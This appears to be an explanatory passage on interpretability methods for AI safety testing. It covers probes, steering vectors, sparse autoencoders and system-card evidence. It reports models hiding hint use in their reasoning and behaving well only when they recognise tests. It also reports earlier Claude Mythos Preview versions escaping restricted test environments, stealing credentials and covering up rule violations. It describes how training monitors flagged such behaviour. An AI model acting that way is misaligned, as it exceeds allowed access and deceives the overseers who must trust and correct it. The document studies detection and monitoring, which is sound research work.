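A behavioural test was enough to show that the third answer depended on the user's suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggested number, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On the square root problem, it kept giving the right answer whatever the user suggested. The graph helped explain how Haiku used the suggestion, but couldn't explain why it attended to the suggestion, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find, which an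 auditor often wouldn't have.

Probes might detect this kind of reasoning without a graph for every prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes on the residual stream could predict this before a model wrote any reasoning, and identify it even when the written reasoning gave little sign of it. Asking each question again without the hint would also reveal the hint's influence, but only if the tester knew what to remove.

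### Evidence in system cards

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 is perhaps the clearest case of interpretability changing the result of a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes this work. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests and deliberately behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

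The tests alone had given 0%, so they revealed this only with the change to the activations. More realistic tests might have revealed it on their own, but DeepMind's team expects them to be very difficult to build, at least in the long term. However, subtracting a vector can have side effects, and the team regards ruling these out as a core difficulty. Some of the 8% may therefore come from the intervention rather than from previously hidden behaviour.

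Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes similar experiments. Anthropic repeated its automated behavioural audits, along with tests for deception and sycophancy, while inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated. It also used activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features to investigate particular behaviours. But the card calls this use of interpretability experimental and treats pilot use, audits and outside testing as the primary behavioural evidence.

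Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals, covering destructive actions, cover-ups and unstated awareness of being evaluated. An independent digest of the card explains in *Section 4b* how Anthropic monitored training. An automated pipeline identified autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). It periodically sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour.

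The digest's *Overview* reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke out of restricted test environments, stole credentials and deliberately covered up rule violations. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during this behaviour.

Someone reading the right transcripts could presumably have noticed many of these actions without the features. The features helped Anthropic find those transcripts, and they can also help interpret them. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or hiding something, and if a concealment feature is active, hiding is more likely. That inference depends on the feature's label being accurate, though, and the feature might also respond to descriptions of concealment. Unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to study through behaviour alone, because it doesn't appear in the model's text.

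### Autoencoders against simple probes

By 2025, researchers had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's team tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

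The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of over 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single autoencoder feature didn't fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even linear probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction did worse on the new prompts, so the reconstruction must have lost some relevant information.

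The comparison put autoencoders at a disadvantage in two ways. The linear probe was almost perfect, so an autoencoder could at best match it. The team had also used autoencoder features to clean the data before training either kind of probe. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut.

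But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws. Across many datasets, their autoencoder probes rarely outperformed simpler probes. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out advantages on other tasks, and Bricken and colleagues found a slight one for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

The autoencoders may have done worse because they failed to learn the right concepts, or because "harmful intent" isn't a combination of just a few concepts in the model. DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

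### Practical or complete understanding

This result contributed to a wider change in the team's approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable version of it in current models, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but this taught them little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Comparisons on practical tasks showed that much more clearly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, makes the same case with the example of Sonnet 4.5, on which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

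The team also doubts that complete reverse-engineering is within reach. Autoencoders still leave substantial errors, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and many important behaviours now involve long reasoning and repeated tool use. The team thinks there is a real chance of very advanced AI within two to five years, so it especially values work that would be useful in that time. It doesn't want ambitious research to stop, but thinks researchers should also judge it by its results on tasks.

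The best argument for complete understanding is that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger. A practical method may detect every kind of deception in its test set and miss one that nobody thought to include. As Barez and colleagues explain, Gao (2025) accepts that current tools fall far short of a full account and proposes measuring progress towards one. Researchers would start with fairly loose tests of whether descriptions of features are accurate and whether circuits are necessary and sufficient, then make the tests stricter as the methods improve. Developers could also build transformers with sparse weights, which would be easier to understand from the start.

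Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that the circuits and regular structures researchers have found are reason to expect more. The company believes developers can eventually design advanced models deliberately instead of accepting them as black boxes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

DeepMind's team has the stronger case about what to do now: its approach has produced results on models that people use. But those results don't refute the argument for complete understanding, because showing that a large model has no hidden goal would require explaining much more of the model than any current method can.

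### False confidence from partial understanding

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of using interpretability for safety. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%. If they search a transcoder's features instead, they may miss a mechanism in the original model that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. Removing a known circuit may not stop the behavior either, because a backup pathway may take over.

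Even a detailed explanation of a small network can prove incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them.

Methods that work in the laboratory can also fail unnoticed in use. For example, a steering vector may stop working on new kinds of text without an error message. Publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests may help attackers avoid triggering the refusal. Simple alternatives often work about as well, and Barez and colleagues note that prompting frequently controls a model's behaviour better than changing its activations.

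They still see a need for internal methods, because a behavioural test can show that a jailbreak works without explaining why the safeguard failed. They recommend combining the two kinds of evidence and stating exactly what an internal search covered. Researchers could report, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores, rather than that the model has none.
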